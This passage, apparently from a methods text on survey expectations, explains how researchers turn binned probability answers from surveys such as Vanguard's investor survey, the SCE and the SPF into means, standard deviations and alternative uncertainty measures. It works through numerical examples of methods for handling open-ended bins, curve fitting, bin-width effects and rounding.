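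The closest evidence comes from a check that used no chart. In the format that asked for a median and quartiles, Leemann and colleagues showed people their three numbers, which divide the possible results into four ranges, and asked whether a result was equally likely to fall in each. People could then change their answers. With this check, the errors for all four distributions added up to 0.65. Without it, the error for one of the lopsided distributions alone was 0.98. People can evidently correct themselves when they see what their answers imply, but a chart beside the answer boxes is easier to ignore than a direct question.

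A picture may also help people with weak number skills. In an experiment with questions about single events, people who marked a chance on a line from 0% to 100% gave fewer answers of 0, 50 and 100 than people who typed a number, and the difference was largest among those with low numeracy. But the line replaced typing, while people using the Vanguard chart still type their answers.

The chart doesn't prevent extreme answers, since at least about a tenth of Vanguard responses put 100 percent in the middle bin with the chart on the screen. Nobody knows whether the share would be higher without the chart. Vanguard could find out by hiding it from a random half of respondents and leaving the boxes, bins and running total as they are. With about 1,000 people in each half, one wave would probably be enough to detect a change of four percentage points in the share of single-bin answers.

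## From bin probabilities to a mean

The bar chart on the Vanguard screen shows respondents the distribution they entered but not its mean. Researchers calculate the mean afterwards, but the bin probabilities alone don't give them enough information to do it. The sample answer that Giglio and colleagues print with their screenshots is a useful test case.

The mean of any subjective distribution splits up by bin:

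mean = p₁m₁ + p₂m₂ + p₃m₃ + p₄m₄ + p₅m₅.

Here pₖ is the probability in the k-th bin, and mₖ is the average return the respondent would expect if she knew the return would fall in that bin. This formula is exact for any distribution. Respondents report every pₖ but not the mₖ, so researchers replace each mₖ with a representative value, vₖ. Their methods differ in how they choose vₖ.

The simplest choice, used for Dan, is to assign each closed bin its midpoint and the open-ended bins −40% and 50%. The table applies this method to the sample answer.

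| Bin | Probability | Representative value | Probability × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below −30% | 7.5% | −40% | −3.00 |
| −30% to −10% | 15% | −20% | −3.00 |
| −10% to 30% | 55% | 10% | 5.50 |
| 30% to 40% | 20% | 35% | 7.00 |
| Above 40% | 2.5% | 50% | 1.25 |

The last column adds up to an implied mean of 7.75%.

Each bin adds an error of pₖ × (vₖ − mₖ), which is large only if the bin has a lot of probability and its assigned value, vₖ, is far from mₖ, the average return the respondent has in mind there. Ben gives 85% to the middle bin, where the returns he has in mind average 14.1%, but the midpoint is 10%. Using midpoints therefore puts his mean at 2.5% instead of 6%. Anna and Clara both get an implied mean of 10%, although their forecasts are ten points apart.

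### What the answer supports on its own

If we assume nothing about where the probability lies inside each bin, the sample answer is consistent with a wide range of means. The mean is lowest if all of each bin's probability is at the bottom edge and highest if it is all at the top edge. Investors in a stock fund can't lose more than they put in, so −100% is a natural bottom edge for the lowest bin. The highest bin has no natural top edge, and the table uses 100%.

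| Bin | Probability | Lowest value | Highest value | Probability × width of bin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below −30% | 7.5% | −100% | −30% | 5.25 |
| −30% to −10% | 15% | −30% | −10% | 3.00 |
| −10% to 30% | 55% | −10% | 30% | 22.00 |
| 30% to 40% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 2.00 |
| Above 40% | 2.5% | 40% | 100% | 1.50 |
| Mean | | −10.5% | 23.25% | 33.75 |

Someone who gave this answer could have an expected return anywhere from −10% to almost 25%. Both extremes require odd beliefs, though her answers don't rule them out. At the lower one, she thinks there is a 55% chance of a return of exactly −10% and no chance of anything between that and 30%.

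The last column shows how much each bin contributes to the gap between the two means. The middle bin accounts for 22 of the 33.75 points, so stricter assumptions about the tails help little. Even if we assumed returns lay between −60% and 60%, the mean could still be anywhere from −7.5% to 22.25%. Splitting the middle bin at 10% would narrow the gap by 11 points, however the respondent divided her 55% between the halves. But the new bins would probably also change the answers, as they did in the experiments with different bins.

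If returns have no upper limit, the mean has no upper limit either. The top bin holds only 2.5% of the probability, but if the average return in that bin were 1,000%, it would add 25 percentage points to the mean. Such an average is implausible, but a researcher has to rule it out by assumption.

### Closing the open-ended bins

The value for an open-ended bin usually comes from an assumed width. Using −40% for the lowest Vanguard bin treats it as 20 points wide, like its neighbour. Using 50% for the highest also treats it as 20 points wide, which is twice the width of its neighbour. Becker and colleagues' rule for inflation makes an open-ended bin twice as wide as its neighbour. Applying that rule at both ends would give values of −50% and 50% and lower the sample mean from 7.75% to 7%. Making each end bin as wide as its neighbour would give a mean of 7.6%.

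These differences are small because the two end bins together have only 10% of the probability. The same choices matter more for the standard deviation because its calculation squares distances from the mean.

Surveys of economic growth have the same problem. In the European SPF of early 1999, the lowest of ten bins for euro-area growth was "less than 0%" and the highest was above 4%. In *Predictive Density Combination Using a Tree-Based Synthesis Function*, Chernis, Hauzenberger and colleagues (2023) extend the two end bins by two standard deviations of GDP growth, estimated from the figures available when the forecasters answered. This ties the width of the end bins to how much growth has varied, so the width changes over time. Suppose the standard deviation rises from 1.5 to 3 points after a severe recession. The lower end of the bottom bin moves from −3% to −6%, and its midpoint from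 −1.5% to −3%. The implied mean of a forecaster who gives that bin 20% then falls by 0.3 points, even if none of the answers change.

For the closed bins, Chernis and colleagues use the reported probabilities directly, because a fitted curve might match them poorly. That is reasonable for bins half a point wide, where a midpoint is off by at most a quarter of a point. The Vanguard growth bins are much wider. If each bin is valued at its midpoint and the end bins are assumed to be as wide as their neighbours, the average answers to the growth question imply a mean of 2.0% a year. The 3% to 9% bin, with 20% of the probability and a midpoint of 6%, contributes 1.2 points of that. But the median respondent's own forecast was 3%, so many people who used this bin were probably thinking of growth just above 3%. Valuing the bin at 4% would lower the implied mean to 1.6%.

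### Historical averages

Vanguard's researchers, Giglio and colleagues, instead mainly use the average of all the past returns that fell inside each bin. They then weight these five averages by the respondent's probabilities.

Under this method, an investor who entered the historical share of returns in each bin would have an implied mean equal to the historical average return, apart from rounding. Using bin midpoints would give her a mean of 10.1%, whatever the historical average was. The method also supplies values for the open-ended bins, so researchers don't have to assume widths for them.

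Using historical averages assumes that respondents' beliefs within each bin resemble history. This is hard to check, and the crash bin's average is based on only about three years of data. But a five-point error in that average would change the mean of the sample answer by less than 0.4 points, while a two-point error in the middle bin's average would change it by 1.1 points. Like the midpoint, the historical average for a bin is the same for every respondent, so Anna and Clara still have identical means.

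Giglio and colleagues report that using bin midpoints, with −40% and 50% for the end bins, doesn't change their results on how closely investors' portfolios follow their expected returns. This is reassuring about that relationship, but it doesn't show that either method gets the average level of expectations right.

Another common assumption is that all values inside a bin are equally likely. The average of each bin is then its midpoint, so the mean is the same as under the midpoint method. The standard deviation is larger because it includes the spread inside each bin.

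### Fitting a curve

All of these methods give a bin the same value for every respondent. A fitted curve gives each respondent her own value for the bin, because it uses her probabilities for the other bins to estimate where inside the bin her probability lies. If she puts more probability in the bin above the middle one than in the bin below it, the curve will usually place more of the middle bin's probability near its upper end.

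Engelberg, Manski and Williams (2009) developed the standard procedure in *Comparing the Point Predictions and Subjective Probability Distributions of Professional Forecasters* to get means and medians they could compare with the forecasters' single-number predictions. The New York Fed adopted it for the SCE, with rules that depend on how many bins a respondent uses. Potter and colleagues describe fitting a uniform distribution to answers in one bin, a triangular distribution to answers in two, and a generalized beta distribution to answers in three or more. Manski describes the original procedure slightly differently, with a triangle for one bin as well as for two. An answer in a single closed bin has the same mean either way, the bin's midpoint, because both shapes are symmetric.

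The triangle for two bins is isosceles. Its base covers the whole of the more likely bin and extends far enough into the other to give that bin its reported probability. Suppose a household assigns a 68% probability to inflation of 2% to 4% and 32% to inflation of 0% to 2%. The base then runs from 0.67% to 4%, and the mean is halfway along it, at 2.33%. Using the bin midpoints instead gives nearly the same mean, 2.36%.

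The rule works less well with uneven bins. If a Vanguard respondent gives 80% to the middle bin and 20% to the one below it, the triangle runs from −28.5% to 30% and has a mean of 0.75%. Using the bin midpoints gives a mean of 4%. If she raised the 20% to between 23% and 50%, the triangle would extend below −30%, into a bin she had given no probability.

The generalized beta curve has four parameters. Two set its lower and upper limits, and two set its shape, so it can be skewed in either direction. The software searches for the parameters that bring the curve's cumulative probabilities at the cut points as close as possible to the respondent's. One beta curve that closely fits the sample answer runs from −65% to 41.2%. It gives the five bins probabilities of 7.8%, 14.2%, 55.4%, 20.0% and 2.6%, and its mean is 9.0%.

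| Bin | Midpoint or assumed value | Average of the curve inside the bin |
|---|---|---|
| Below −30% | −40% | −40.6% |
| −30% to −10% | −20% | −19.0% |
| −10% to 30% | 10% | 12.3% |
| 30% to 40% | 35% | 35.1% |
| Above 40% | 50% | 40.6% |

Fitting a curve is therefore another way of choosing the five values. Most of the difference from 7.75% comes from the middle bin, where a value 2.3 points higher, weighted by a probability of 55%, adds almost 1.3 points to the mean. A little comes from the probabilities, which change slightly when the curve fits imperfectly.

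The curve's average in the middle bin is higher because the respondent's probability per percentage point of return rises across the neighbouring bins. It is 0.75% in the bin below, about 1.4% in the middle bin, and 2% in the bin above, which is ten points wide and was given 20%. The curve rises through all three bins and continues rising until 41.2%, where it ends. Taken literally, this makes a return just over 41% the most likely and a return of 42% impossible, which the person who typed the sample answer surely didn't mean. A close fit to five numbers is weak evidence that the curve has the right shape.

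A poor fit can still give a reasonable mean. The normal curve that best fits the same answer has a mean of about 8%, but it puts 9% of the probability above 40%, where the respondent put 2.5%, and only 9% between 30% and 40%, where she put 20%. These two errors partly cancel in the mean.

Curve fitting fails for answers like Ben's, which leave an empty bin between two filled ones. In the New York Fed's trials, only 1.3% to 1.6% of respondents left such gaps, so dropping them would barely change a survey's average. But a study of crash fears has to include people like Ben, because they are the ones who think a crash is likely.

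### Bounds for smooth beliefs

The bounds on the sample answer are very wide because they allow beliefs that pile up at the edges of bins. Fitting a beta curve gives one exact number, but it requires strong assumptions. Almuzara, Crump and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Survey Density Forecasts*, take an intermediate approach. They consider every curve that reproduces a respondent's bin answers exactly, limit the size of the fourth derivative to exclude curves that bend too abruptly, and find the lowest and highest means among the rest. To compute this interval, they divide the range of possible outcomes into at most about 1,000 points and solve one linear optimisation problem for each end.

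The result depends on how sharply the researchers let the curve bend. In the main version, they fit a beta curve and a skewed bell curve to the answers and take the limit on bending from whichever fits better. In the strictest version, they lower that limit until only the smoothest curves that match the answers remain. They can also add assumptions, such as a single peak, or allow for rounding by treating an answer of 20% as anything from 17.5% to 22.5%.

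They applied the method to 140,942 answers to the SCE's one-year inflation question, from June 2013 to June 2024. Of these, 65,423 put some probability in an open-ended bin, so the answers alone can't limit the mean. For those bins, they made the curve fall almost to zero by 38% inflation or deflation. One respondent's answers alone allowed a mean anywhere from 1.2% to 3.4%, and the smoothness limit narrowed that range to between 2.13% and 2.39%. Across respondents, the limit narrowed the range by a median of more than 1.7 percentage points.

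In the same example, the beta curve had a mean of 2.42%, just outside the narrower range. The beta mean fell inside the interval for 71.5% of answers in the main version and for only 11.9% in the strictest one. The second figure overstates the disagreement, because an interval can be so narrow that the beta mean misses it by a few hundredths of a point. But the strictest intervals were sometimes as wide as 2.6 points, so for some respondents even a strong assumption about smoothness leaves the mean quite uncertain.

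Fitting a smooth distribution also assumes that people's beliefs are smooth. Ben's beliefs are not, because they consist of three separate returns. Almuzara and colleagues excluded answers that, like his, had a gap between bins, as well as answers that used only one bin. At least about a tenth of Vanguard responses used only one bin and would have been excluded.

### When the choice matters

The values assigned to the bins matter most for statements about the level of expected returns. With midpoints, the average answers in the first 21 Vanguard waves imply an expected return of 5.9%. The middle bin has 70% of the probability, so each percentage point added to its value raises the result by 0.7 points. If the returns respondents had in mind for that bin averaged 8% instead of the 10% midpoint, the figure would be 4.5%. Both averages are consistent with the bin answers, so the 5.9% estimate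 depends partly on the researcher's choice of values.

Comparisons between people are safer, because an error that is the same for everyone cancels out. If a method made every respondent's mean two points too high, the gap between optimists and pessimists would not change. But methods can also stretch or shrink that gap. For example, if Frank gives 95% to the middle bin and 5% to the bin below it, while Grace gives 95% to the middle bin and 5% to the bin above it, the difference between their means can depend on the method.

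| Method | Frank's mean | Grace's mean | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoints | 8.5% | 11.25% | 2.75 points |
| Triangle | 6.2% | 13.8% | 7.5 points |

Both methods rank Grace above Frank, but the triangle makes the gap 2.7 times as large. It uses the 5% to infer where the other 95% lies, which the midpoint method does not. The choice of method would therefore affect an estimate of how strongly portfolios respond to beliefs. If Grace held five percentage points more of her savings in stocks than Frank, each extra point of expected return would go with 1.8 points more in stocks under the midpoint method and 0.7 under the triangle. The choice matters much less for studies that only need to sort people into optimists and pessimists.

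A constant error also cancels out of changes over time if people's beliefs inside each bin don't shift, but in a crash they may. Between February and March 2020, the 10th percentile of Vanguard respondents' one-year point forecasts fell from 2% to −10%, and the 90th fell from 12% to 10%. The middle 80% of forecasts therefore stayed within the range of the middle bin in both months. An investor who went from being sure of 8% to being sure of 0% would have put 100% on that bin both times. Her implied mean would be 10% in both months using midpoints, and it would also stay the same using historical averages or a uniform curve.

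The implied mean falls only when respondents move probability across a cut point into a lower bin, and the size of the fall depends on the values assigned to the end bins. The average disaster probability rose by 3.5 percentage points between those two waves. If all of that came from the middle bin, the implied mean fell by 1.75 points with the lowest bin valued at −40%, and by 2.45 points with it valued at −60%.

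High inflation raised the same issue in the SCE's top bin, inflation of 12% or higher. The average probability in that bin had risen by more than 13 points by March 2022, so giving the bin a fixed value of 20% instead of 16% would make the rise in average expected inflation at least half a point larger. The New York Fed's published figure for expected inflation is less sensitive to this choice because it is the median of the individual means, which are calculated from the bin answers and not the point forecasts. Raising the mean of a household that is already well above the median doesn't change the median.

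## From bin probabilities to a standard deviation

To calculate a mean, a researcher has to fill in one unknown for each bin, the average return the respondent has in mind there. A standard deviation needs a second unknown, the spread of the returns inside the bin. The exact formula for the variance, whose square root is the standard deviation, has one part for each:

variance = [p₁(m₁ − mean)² + … + p₅(m₅ − mean)²] + [p₁s₁² + … + p₅s₅²].

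As before, pₖ is the probability in the k-th bin and mₖ is the average return inside it. sₖ is the standard deviation of the returns inside the bin. The first bracket measures how far apart the bin averages are, and the second measures the spread within the bins. Respondents report only the pₖ, so for the Vanguard question a researcher has to supply five values of sₖ as well as the five values of mₖ.

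If someone puts all 100 points in the bin from −10% to 30%, the variance between bins is zero, so the whole variance comes from the researcher's assumption about how probability is spread within that bin.

| Assumed returns inside the bin | Mean | Variance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at the midpoint | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| Isosceles triangle across the bin | 10% | 40²/24 = 66.7 | 8.2 |
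| All values equally likely | 10% | 40²/12 = 133.3 | 11.5 |
| Half at each edge | 10% | 20² = 400 | 20 |

The four assumptions give the same mean but different standard deviations. When a respondent puts all the probability in one bin, Engelberg and colleagues fit a triangle to the answer, while the New York Fed assumes that all values in the bin are equally likely. The Fed's method therefore gives a standard deviation 41% larger for the same answer.

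Anna is sure of about 6% and Clara of about 16%, but both give this answer. A researcher who treats all values in the bin as equally likely would calculate a pooled variance of 133.3 and attribute all of it to individual uncertainty. The actual pooled variance is 25.2, of which 25 comes from the disagreement between Anna and Clara.

Single-bin answers, which may reflect confidence, rounding or haste, are common enough to matter. Krüger and Pavlova (2023), in *Quantifying subjective uncertainty in survey expectations*, counted them in the SCE and the US SPF from early 2014 to early 2020. Households in the SCE put all the probability in one bin in 12.6% of answers about inflation a year ahead and 26.8% of answers about their own earnings. Professionals in the SPF did so in 2% or fewer of their answers about inflation.

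### The sample answer again

The sample answer from the Vanguard screenshots assigns some probability to each of the five bins. The table uses the same representative values as before, which gave a mean of 7.75%. The last column shows what each bin adds to the variance if all values inside it are equally likely and each open-ended bin is 20 points wide.

| Bin | Probability | Value | Distance from the mean | Distance squared × probability | Added by spread inside the bin |
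|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below −30% | 7.5% | −40% | −47.75 | 171.0 | 2.5 |
| −30% to −10% | 15% | −20% | −27.75 | 115.5 | 5.0 |
| −10% to 30% | 55% | 10% | +2.25 | 2.8 | 73.3 |
| 30% to 40% | 20% | 35% | +27.25 | 148.5 | 1.7 |
| Above 40% | 2.5% | 50% | +42.25 | 44.6 | 0.8 |
| Total | | | | 482.4 | 83.3 |

With midpoints alone, the variance is 482.4 and the standard deviation is 22.0. Adding the last column raises the variance to 565.8 and the standard deviation to 23.8. The standard deviation is 23.5 for the beta curve fitted to this answer in the calculation of the mean, and about 24 for the best-fitting normal curve.

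These figures agree well partly because the methods assign similar average returns to the lowest bin. If that bin ran from −30% to −90%, its midpoint would be −60% instead of −40%, and the midpoint standard deviation would rise from 22.0 to 25.6. The bin would then account for half of the variance, up from 35%, although it holds only 7.5% of the probability. The mean would fall by only 1.5 points.

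If we assume only that returns lie between −100% and 100%, the sample answer is consistent with any standard deviation from 16.7 to 41.8. The standard deviation is lowest if the respondent expects the mildest possible returns in the outer bins and a single return in the middle bin. It is highest if she expects the most extreme possible returns in the outer bins and splits the middle bin's probability between −10% and 30%. Narrowing the limits to −60% and 60% lowers the maximum to 32.7. This removes more than a third of the range for the standard deviation but only about an eighth of the range for the mean, because most of the uncertainty about the mean came from the middle bin, which the tighter limits don't affect.

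A small probability in an extreme bin can also change the standard deviation a lot. If Anna moved one percentage point from the middle bin to the crash bin, her midpoint standard deviation would rise from 0 to 5.0, or to 7.0 if the crash value were −60%.

### How researchers close the open-ended bins

In most years hardly any professional forecasters use the top inflation bin of the European SPF, so its assumed width makes little difference, but in 2022 and 2023 many did. Vansteenberghe (2026), in *Uncertain and Asymmetric Forecasts*, assumes this bin runs from 5% to 10.62%, the highest euro-area inflation rate in the data, which puts its midpoint at 7.81%.

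Suppose a forecaster gives 70% to inflation between 4.5% and 5%, and 30% to the top bin. Her variance is then 1.97 and her standard deviation 1.4 points. If the top bin had the same half-point width as its neighbour, the same answers would give a variance of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.2 points, about a sixth as large. Vansteenberghe therefore treats the level of uncertainty in those rounds as a rough order of magnitude.

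Households use the open-ended bins far more often. In the SCE, 38.9% of the answers about inflation a year ahead put some probability in at least one of them. Krüger and Pavlova first set the outer limits of these bins at −16% and 16%, which makes them as wide as their neighbours. When they tried −38% and 38%, the largest standard deviations became much larger. They couldn't rule out the wider limits as implausible, because 5% of households had given a point forecast of 25% or more.

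Sometimes the cut points are the problem. Between 2014 and early 2020, 52.3% of answers to the US SPF's unemployment question used an outer bin, because the lowest bin was "less than 4%" and unemployment was close to or below 4% for much of that time. The Philadelphia Fed changed those bins in the second quarter of 2020.

### Vanguard's method

Giglio and colleagues use past returns to estimate the spread inside each bin, as they did for the mean. They split every bin into ranges five percentage points wide and calculate how often past one-year returns fell in each range. Then they divide the respondent's probability for the bin among its ranges in the same proportions. For example, if a tenth of the past returns in the middle bin were between 0% and 5%, that range would get 5.5% of the 55% in the sample answer. They calculate the standard deviation from the midpoints and probabilities of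 these ranges.

Unlike using midpoints alone, this method counts the spread inside each bin. But it assigns every respondent the same average return and spread within a given bin, so respondents differ only in their pₖ. If past returns were spread evenly over the eight ranges of the middle bin, Anna and Clara would therefore both get a standard deviation of about 11.5 points. The method also can't capture a respondent's fear of a crash much deeper than the worst one in the historical data.

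The resulting standard deviation depends heavily on the outer bins. Its correlation is 0.55 with the disaster probability but only −0.09 with the expected one-year return. Part of the correlation with the disaster probability is arithmetic. Moving ten percentage points from the middle bin of the sample answer to the crash bin raises the midpoint standard deviation from 22.0 to 26.2.

Some evidence suggests that the measure also captures real uncertainty. Giglio and colleagues compared people who had answered at least three waves, adjusting for age, sex, wealth and other characteristics. Those in the highest category of stated confidence had a standard deviation 4.8 points lower than those in the lowest. But their disaster probability was also 9.1 points lower, so the two differences may largely come from the same answers in the crash bin.

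### Narrower bins look like greater certainty

If all bins have width w, treating every value inside a bin as equally likely adds w²/12 to the variance calculated from midpoints. Sheppard's correction, a standard adjustment, subtracts the same amount. The two adjustments differ because they rest on different assumptions about how probability is distributed within the bins.

Sheppard's correction assumes a smooth distribution with a central hump and tapering sides. In a bin to the right of the hump, most of the probability lies towards the left of the bin, closer to the mean than the midpoint is. Using midpoints therefore exaggerates distances from the mean, which raises the estimated variance by more than ignoring the spread inside the bins lowers it. The even-spread method instead assumes that the probability is level within each bin and drops abruptly at the cut points.

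If a forecaster's beliefs about inflation follow a normal distribution with a mean of 2% and a standard deviation of 0.7 percentage points, their true variance is 0.49. If she reports those beliefs exactly in one-point bins with cut points at whole numbers, the variance calculated from bin midpoints is 0.57. With half-point bins it is 0.51. Subtracting w²/12, where w is the bin width, gives 0.49 in both cases. This correction is 0.083 for the wide bins and 0.021 for the narrow ones.

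The correction is useful only for people whose probabilities follow a smooth pattern across several bins. Anna put all her probability in one Vanguard bin 40 points wide, so the correction would give her a variance of −133.

In the US SPF, bin width has caused a much larger problem than this correction can fix. From 1992, the survey asked for probabilities for the GDP price index, a broad measure of inflation, in ten one-point bins. In 2014 it switched to ten half-point bins. Vansteenberghe reports that the average measured variance fell from 0.740 to 0.346 across the change. Someone unaware of the new bins could conclude from the series that forecasters had become much more certain.

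If forecasters had kept the same smooth beliefs and reported them exactly, the variance would have fallen by only about 0.06, the difference between the two values of w²/12 and less than a sixth of the actual fall. If they had instead typed the same percentages into bins half as wide, the variance would have dropped to a quarter of its old level, or 0.185. The actual figure lies between these two predictions, which fits the finding that professionals fill only slightly more bins when the bins are narrower. True uncertainty may also have changed, since the two averages cover different years. The narrower scale also leaves more of the possible outcomes in open-ended bins, which Vansteenberghe treats as only one bin wide.

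The change of bins can also produce false findings about policy. In January 2012, two years before the switch, the Federal Reserve announced an inflation objective of 2%. Before the announcement, the variance in the GDP price data rose by 0.291 for each point between a forecaster's expected inflation and 2%. Afterwards, it rose by only 0.072. This drop could be mistaken for an effect of the announcement, because 1,446 of the 1,744 answers after it used the new bins. When Vansteenberghe allowed for both events, the change of bins accounted for the drop, and the estimated effect of the announcement was an increase too small to distinguish from zero.

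Since 2007, the same survey has asked about two measures of core inflation, which excludes food and energy, and it has never changed their bins. After the announcement, the variance in those answers rose more steeply with expected inflation above 2%, the opposite of what the GDP price data seemed to show. The extra rise per point was 0.924 for core consumer prices and 0.524 for the other measure.

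Comparisons between surveys have the same weakness. Glas and Hartmann point out that the US SPF's bins are usually twice as wide as the European ones, but forecasters in both surveys fill about the same number. At least some of the higher uncertainty that American forecasters report therefore comes from the questionnaire.

The Vanguard survey's standard deviations likewise can't be set directly beside those of a survey of stock returns with another scale.

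### Measures that need fewer assumptions

The interquartile range, the width of the middle half of a distribution, doesn't depend on how far the open-ended bins extend unless one of them holds more than a quarter of the probability. To find it, researchers usually treat values inside a bin as equally likely. In the sample answer, 22.5% of the probability is below −10%, so the 25th percentile is 2.5/55 of the way across the middle bin, at −8.2%. The 75th percentile is 52.5/55 of the way across, at 28.2%, which makes the interquartile range 36.4 points. It stays the same whether returns in the lowest bin average −40% or −60%.

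The interquartile range is less useful with the Vanguard scale because at least half of the responses put 75% or more in the middle bin, so both quartiles are inside it. For these responses, the calculated interquartile range is between 20 and 26.7 points, but the true one could be anywhere from zero to 40. Ben's calculated range is 23.5 points, but the middle half of his beliefs runs only from 12% to 16%. The interquartile range also does not reflect the risk of a crash, which is what makes him uncertain.

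Researchers can also use the probability of a specific event, such as a disaster, defined as a return below −30%. They can read this probability directly from the answers, without assuming anything about bin widths or the shape of the distribution, as long as the event's boundaries are cut points. The sample answer gives a 7.5% chance of losing more than 30%, a 22.5% chance of losing more than 10%, and a 45% chance of a return outside the middle bin. Giglio and colleagues consider the disaster probability a better measure of investors' perceived risk than the variance, because it is more closely related to their portfolios.

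Krüger and Pavlova propose a measure that uses all the cut points but none of their values. For each cut point, multiply the probability below it by the probability above it, then add up the products:

P₁(1 − P₁) + P₂(1 − P₂) + P₃(1 − P₃) + P₄(1 − P₄),

where Pₖ is the cumulative probability at the k-th cut point. A product is zero if the respondent is sure which side of the cut point the return will fall on, and reaches its maximum of 0.25 if she thinks both sides are equally likely. On the five-bin Vanguard scale, the total runs from 0, for someone who uses one bin, to 1, for someone who puts half on each outer bin. They call it the *expected ranked probability score*. The ranked probability score is a penalty that forecasters receive for putting probability far from the bin that contains the actual outcome, and the measure is the average penalty a respondent should expect if her own probabilities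 are right.

The table compares the measures for four answers to the Vanguard question. Dan, who has no view, gives 20% to every bin.

| | Anna | Ben | Sample answer | Dan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True standard deviation | 0.4 | 19.4 | unknown | none |
| Standard deviation, midpoints | 0 | 17.9 | 22.0 | 33.4 |
| Standard deviation, even spread | 11.5 | 20.9 | 23.8 | 34.1 |
| Interquartile range, even spread | 20 | 23.5 | 36.4 | 62.5 |
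| Expected ranked probability score | 0 | 0.26 | 0.44 | 0.80 |
| Disaster probability | 0% | 15% | 7.5% | 20% |

The four rank in the same order on most of the measures, but Ben ranks above the sample answer on disaster probability. A researcher studying who fears a crash would choose a different measure from one studying who is unsure in general.

The expected ranked probability score is useful because a small change in an answer changes it only slightly. Krüger and Pavlova tested this with 15,961 SCE answers that used two neighbouring bins, neither open-ended. They moved one percentage point of probability into the next bin on the left, and separately into the next bin on the right. Then they checked whether the measures still ranked people in the same order. A rank correlation of 1 means the order didn't change.

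| Measure | One point moved left | One point moved right |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation from a fitted curve | 0.66 | 0.38 |
| Interquartile range from a fitted curve | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| Standard deviation from midpoints | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Expected ranked probability score | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The curve-fitting method does badly here because it fits a triangle to two bins and a beta curve to three, so moving one percentage point of probability into a third bin is enough to switch shapes. The beta curve then stretches over the whole new bin. Moves to the right distorted the results more because many of these people had used the bins from 2% to 4% and from 4% to 8%, and the next bin on the right is twice as wide as the next one on the left. The midpoint method did well, but this test left out the open-ended bins, which cause most of its problems.

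Because the score ignores the values of the cut points, it can be the same for answers with different standard deviations. An investor who splits her probability equally between the top two Vanguard bins scores 0.25, as does one who splits it equally between the middle bin and the one below, although their midpoint standard deviations are 7.5 and 15 respectively. The score also depends on the number of cut points. For the forecaster with the normal curve, it would rise from 0.40 with one-point bins to 0.79 with half-point bins, so halving the width of a survey's bins would make respondents appear much more uncertain even if their beliefs had not changed and they reported them exactly.

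Krüger and Pavlova recommend their measure for individual households, whose answers are noisy. They think fitted curves may suit professionals and averages over many people better. The choice of measure matters less for a survey's average uncertainty, because small jumps in individual measures tend to cancel out.

### Allowing for rounding and unusual shapes

Rounding can distort all of these measures because it changes the probabilities themselves, as it did for Emma. Glas and Hartmann linked some professionals' small variances to rounding, and these forecasters also tend to use few bins. In late 2016, for example, one European forecaster used few bins and reported probabilities for that year's inflation in multiples of ten, while another gave precise figures across many bins.

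Glas and Hartmann's simplest correction is to average the variances of only the forecasters who don't round. Researchers can do this without waiting to see how accurate the forecasts were. However, it discards a lot of data, since more than 75% of the US and European SPF answers seem to be rounded to some extent. The remaining forecasters may also rely more on formal models. In special questionnaires sent to the European panel, the share of forecasters who relied on such models was about the same as the share who didn't round. The corrected average may therefore describe the uncertainty of forecasters who use models better than that of forecasters who rely on judgment.

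The share of forecasters who round has also changed over time. Suppose those who round have an average variance of 0.3 and the others 0.6. If the share of the others rises from 20% to 40%, the survey's average variance rises from 0.36 to 0.42 even if nobody's beliefs change. Glas and Hartmann think a growing share of unrounded answers explains part of the path of measured uncertainty since the financial crisis. Their correction would probably not work for the Vanguard survey, because so many investors answer in fives and tens that few would remain.

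Bassetti, Casarin and Del Negro (2022), in *A Bayesian Approach for Inference on Probabilistic Surveys*, address the problem of shape with a *nonparametric* method, which doesn't assume a single family of curves such as the beta. The method is also *Bayesian*, so it starts from a broad set of possible distributions and updates their probabilities using the answers. It gives a range of plausible standard deviations instead of one figure. The range would be wide for an answer like Anna's, which fits both a standard deviation of 0 and one of 20.

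They applied the method to the US SPF's probabilities for output growth and inflation from 1982 to 2022 and asked whether forecasters who report more uncertainty make larger errors. Another version of the paper, *A Bayesian Approach to Inference on Probabilistic Surveys*, reports that for forecasts made almost two years ahead, there was no relationship for growth, either between forecasters or over time, and only a weak one for inflation. As the forecast horizon shortened, the relationship became one-to-one. At long horizons, then, even a flexible estimator produces standard deviations that are of little use for predicting the size of errors in growth forecasts.

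## Asking for a distribution without preset bins

Preset bins influence people's answers and don't show how respondents would spread probability within each bin. Some surveys avoid both problems by letting respondents choose the values. Ben's beliefs about stock returns illustrate what each of these formats would record.

### Naming outcomes, then giving probabilities

A *scenario question* asks for a low, a medium and a high outcome, and then for the probability of each. Ben would name −40%, 12% and 16% and give them probabilities of 15%, 40% and 45%. The researcher can compute his mean of 6% and his standard deviation of 19.4 percentage points without assuming any bin widths or distribution shapes.

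The question suits Ben because he has exactly three outcomes in mind. Most people's beliefs are smoother, and it is unclear to them how low the "low" outcome should be. An investor might answer −10%, 8% and 26%, with probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%, which gives a standard deviation of 12.7 percentage points. With roughly the same beliefs, she might instead answer −30%, 8% and 46%, with probabilities of 10%, 80% and 10%, which gives 17.0 points.

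The Atlanta Fed's Survey of Business Uncertainty asks executives to name five possible outcomes, from lowest to highest, for their own firm's sales growth, employment or investment, and to give each a probability. Suppose a manager names sales growth of −5%, 0%, 3%, 6% and 12%, with probabilities of 10%, 20%, 40%, 20% and 10%. Her answers have a mean of 3.1% and a standard deviation of 4.3 percentage points. Altig, Barrero and colleagues explain in *Surveying Business Uncertainty* (2019) that firms differ too much for one set of bins to suit them all. The format is probably familiar to most respondents, since more than 70% are chief executives or have a finance-related job, and business schools teach managers to think in scenarios. The median respondent finishes in 4.4 minutes.

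Managers who reported more uncertainty made larger forecast errors, so their answers were informative. But the errors were on average four times as large as their distributions implied, so they were overconfident even though they had chosen the values themselves.

### Limits, percentiles and repeated choices

The Bank of Italy's 1995 household survey used a shorter format. Guiso, Jappelli and Pistaferri (2002) used the answers to study expected earnings in *An Empirical Analysis of Earnings and Employment Risk*. People gave the lowest and highest earnings they thought possible, and then the chance of earning more than the midpoint. For returns, Ben would give −40% and 16%, and then an 85% chance of a return above the midpoint of −12%. The researcher has to assume how the probability is spread within each half of the range.

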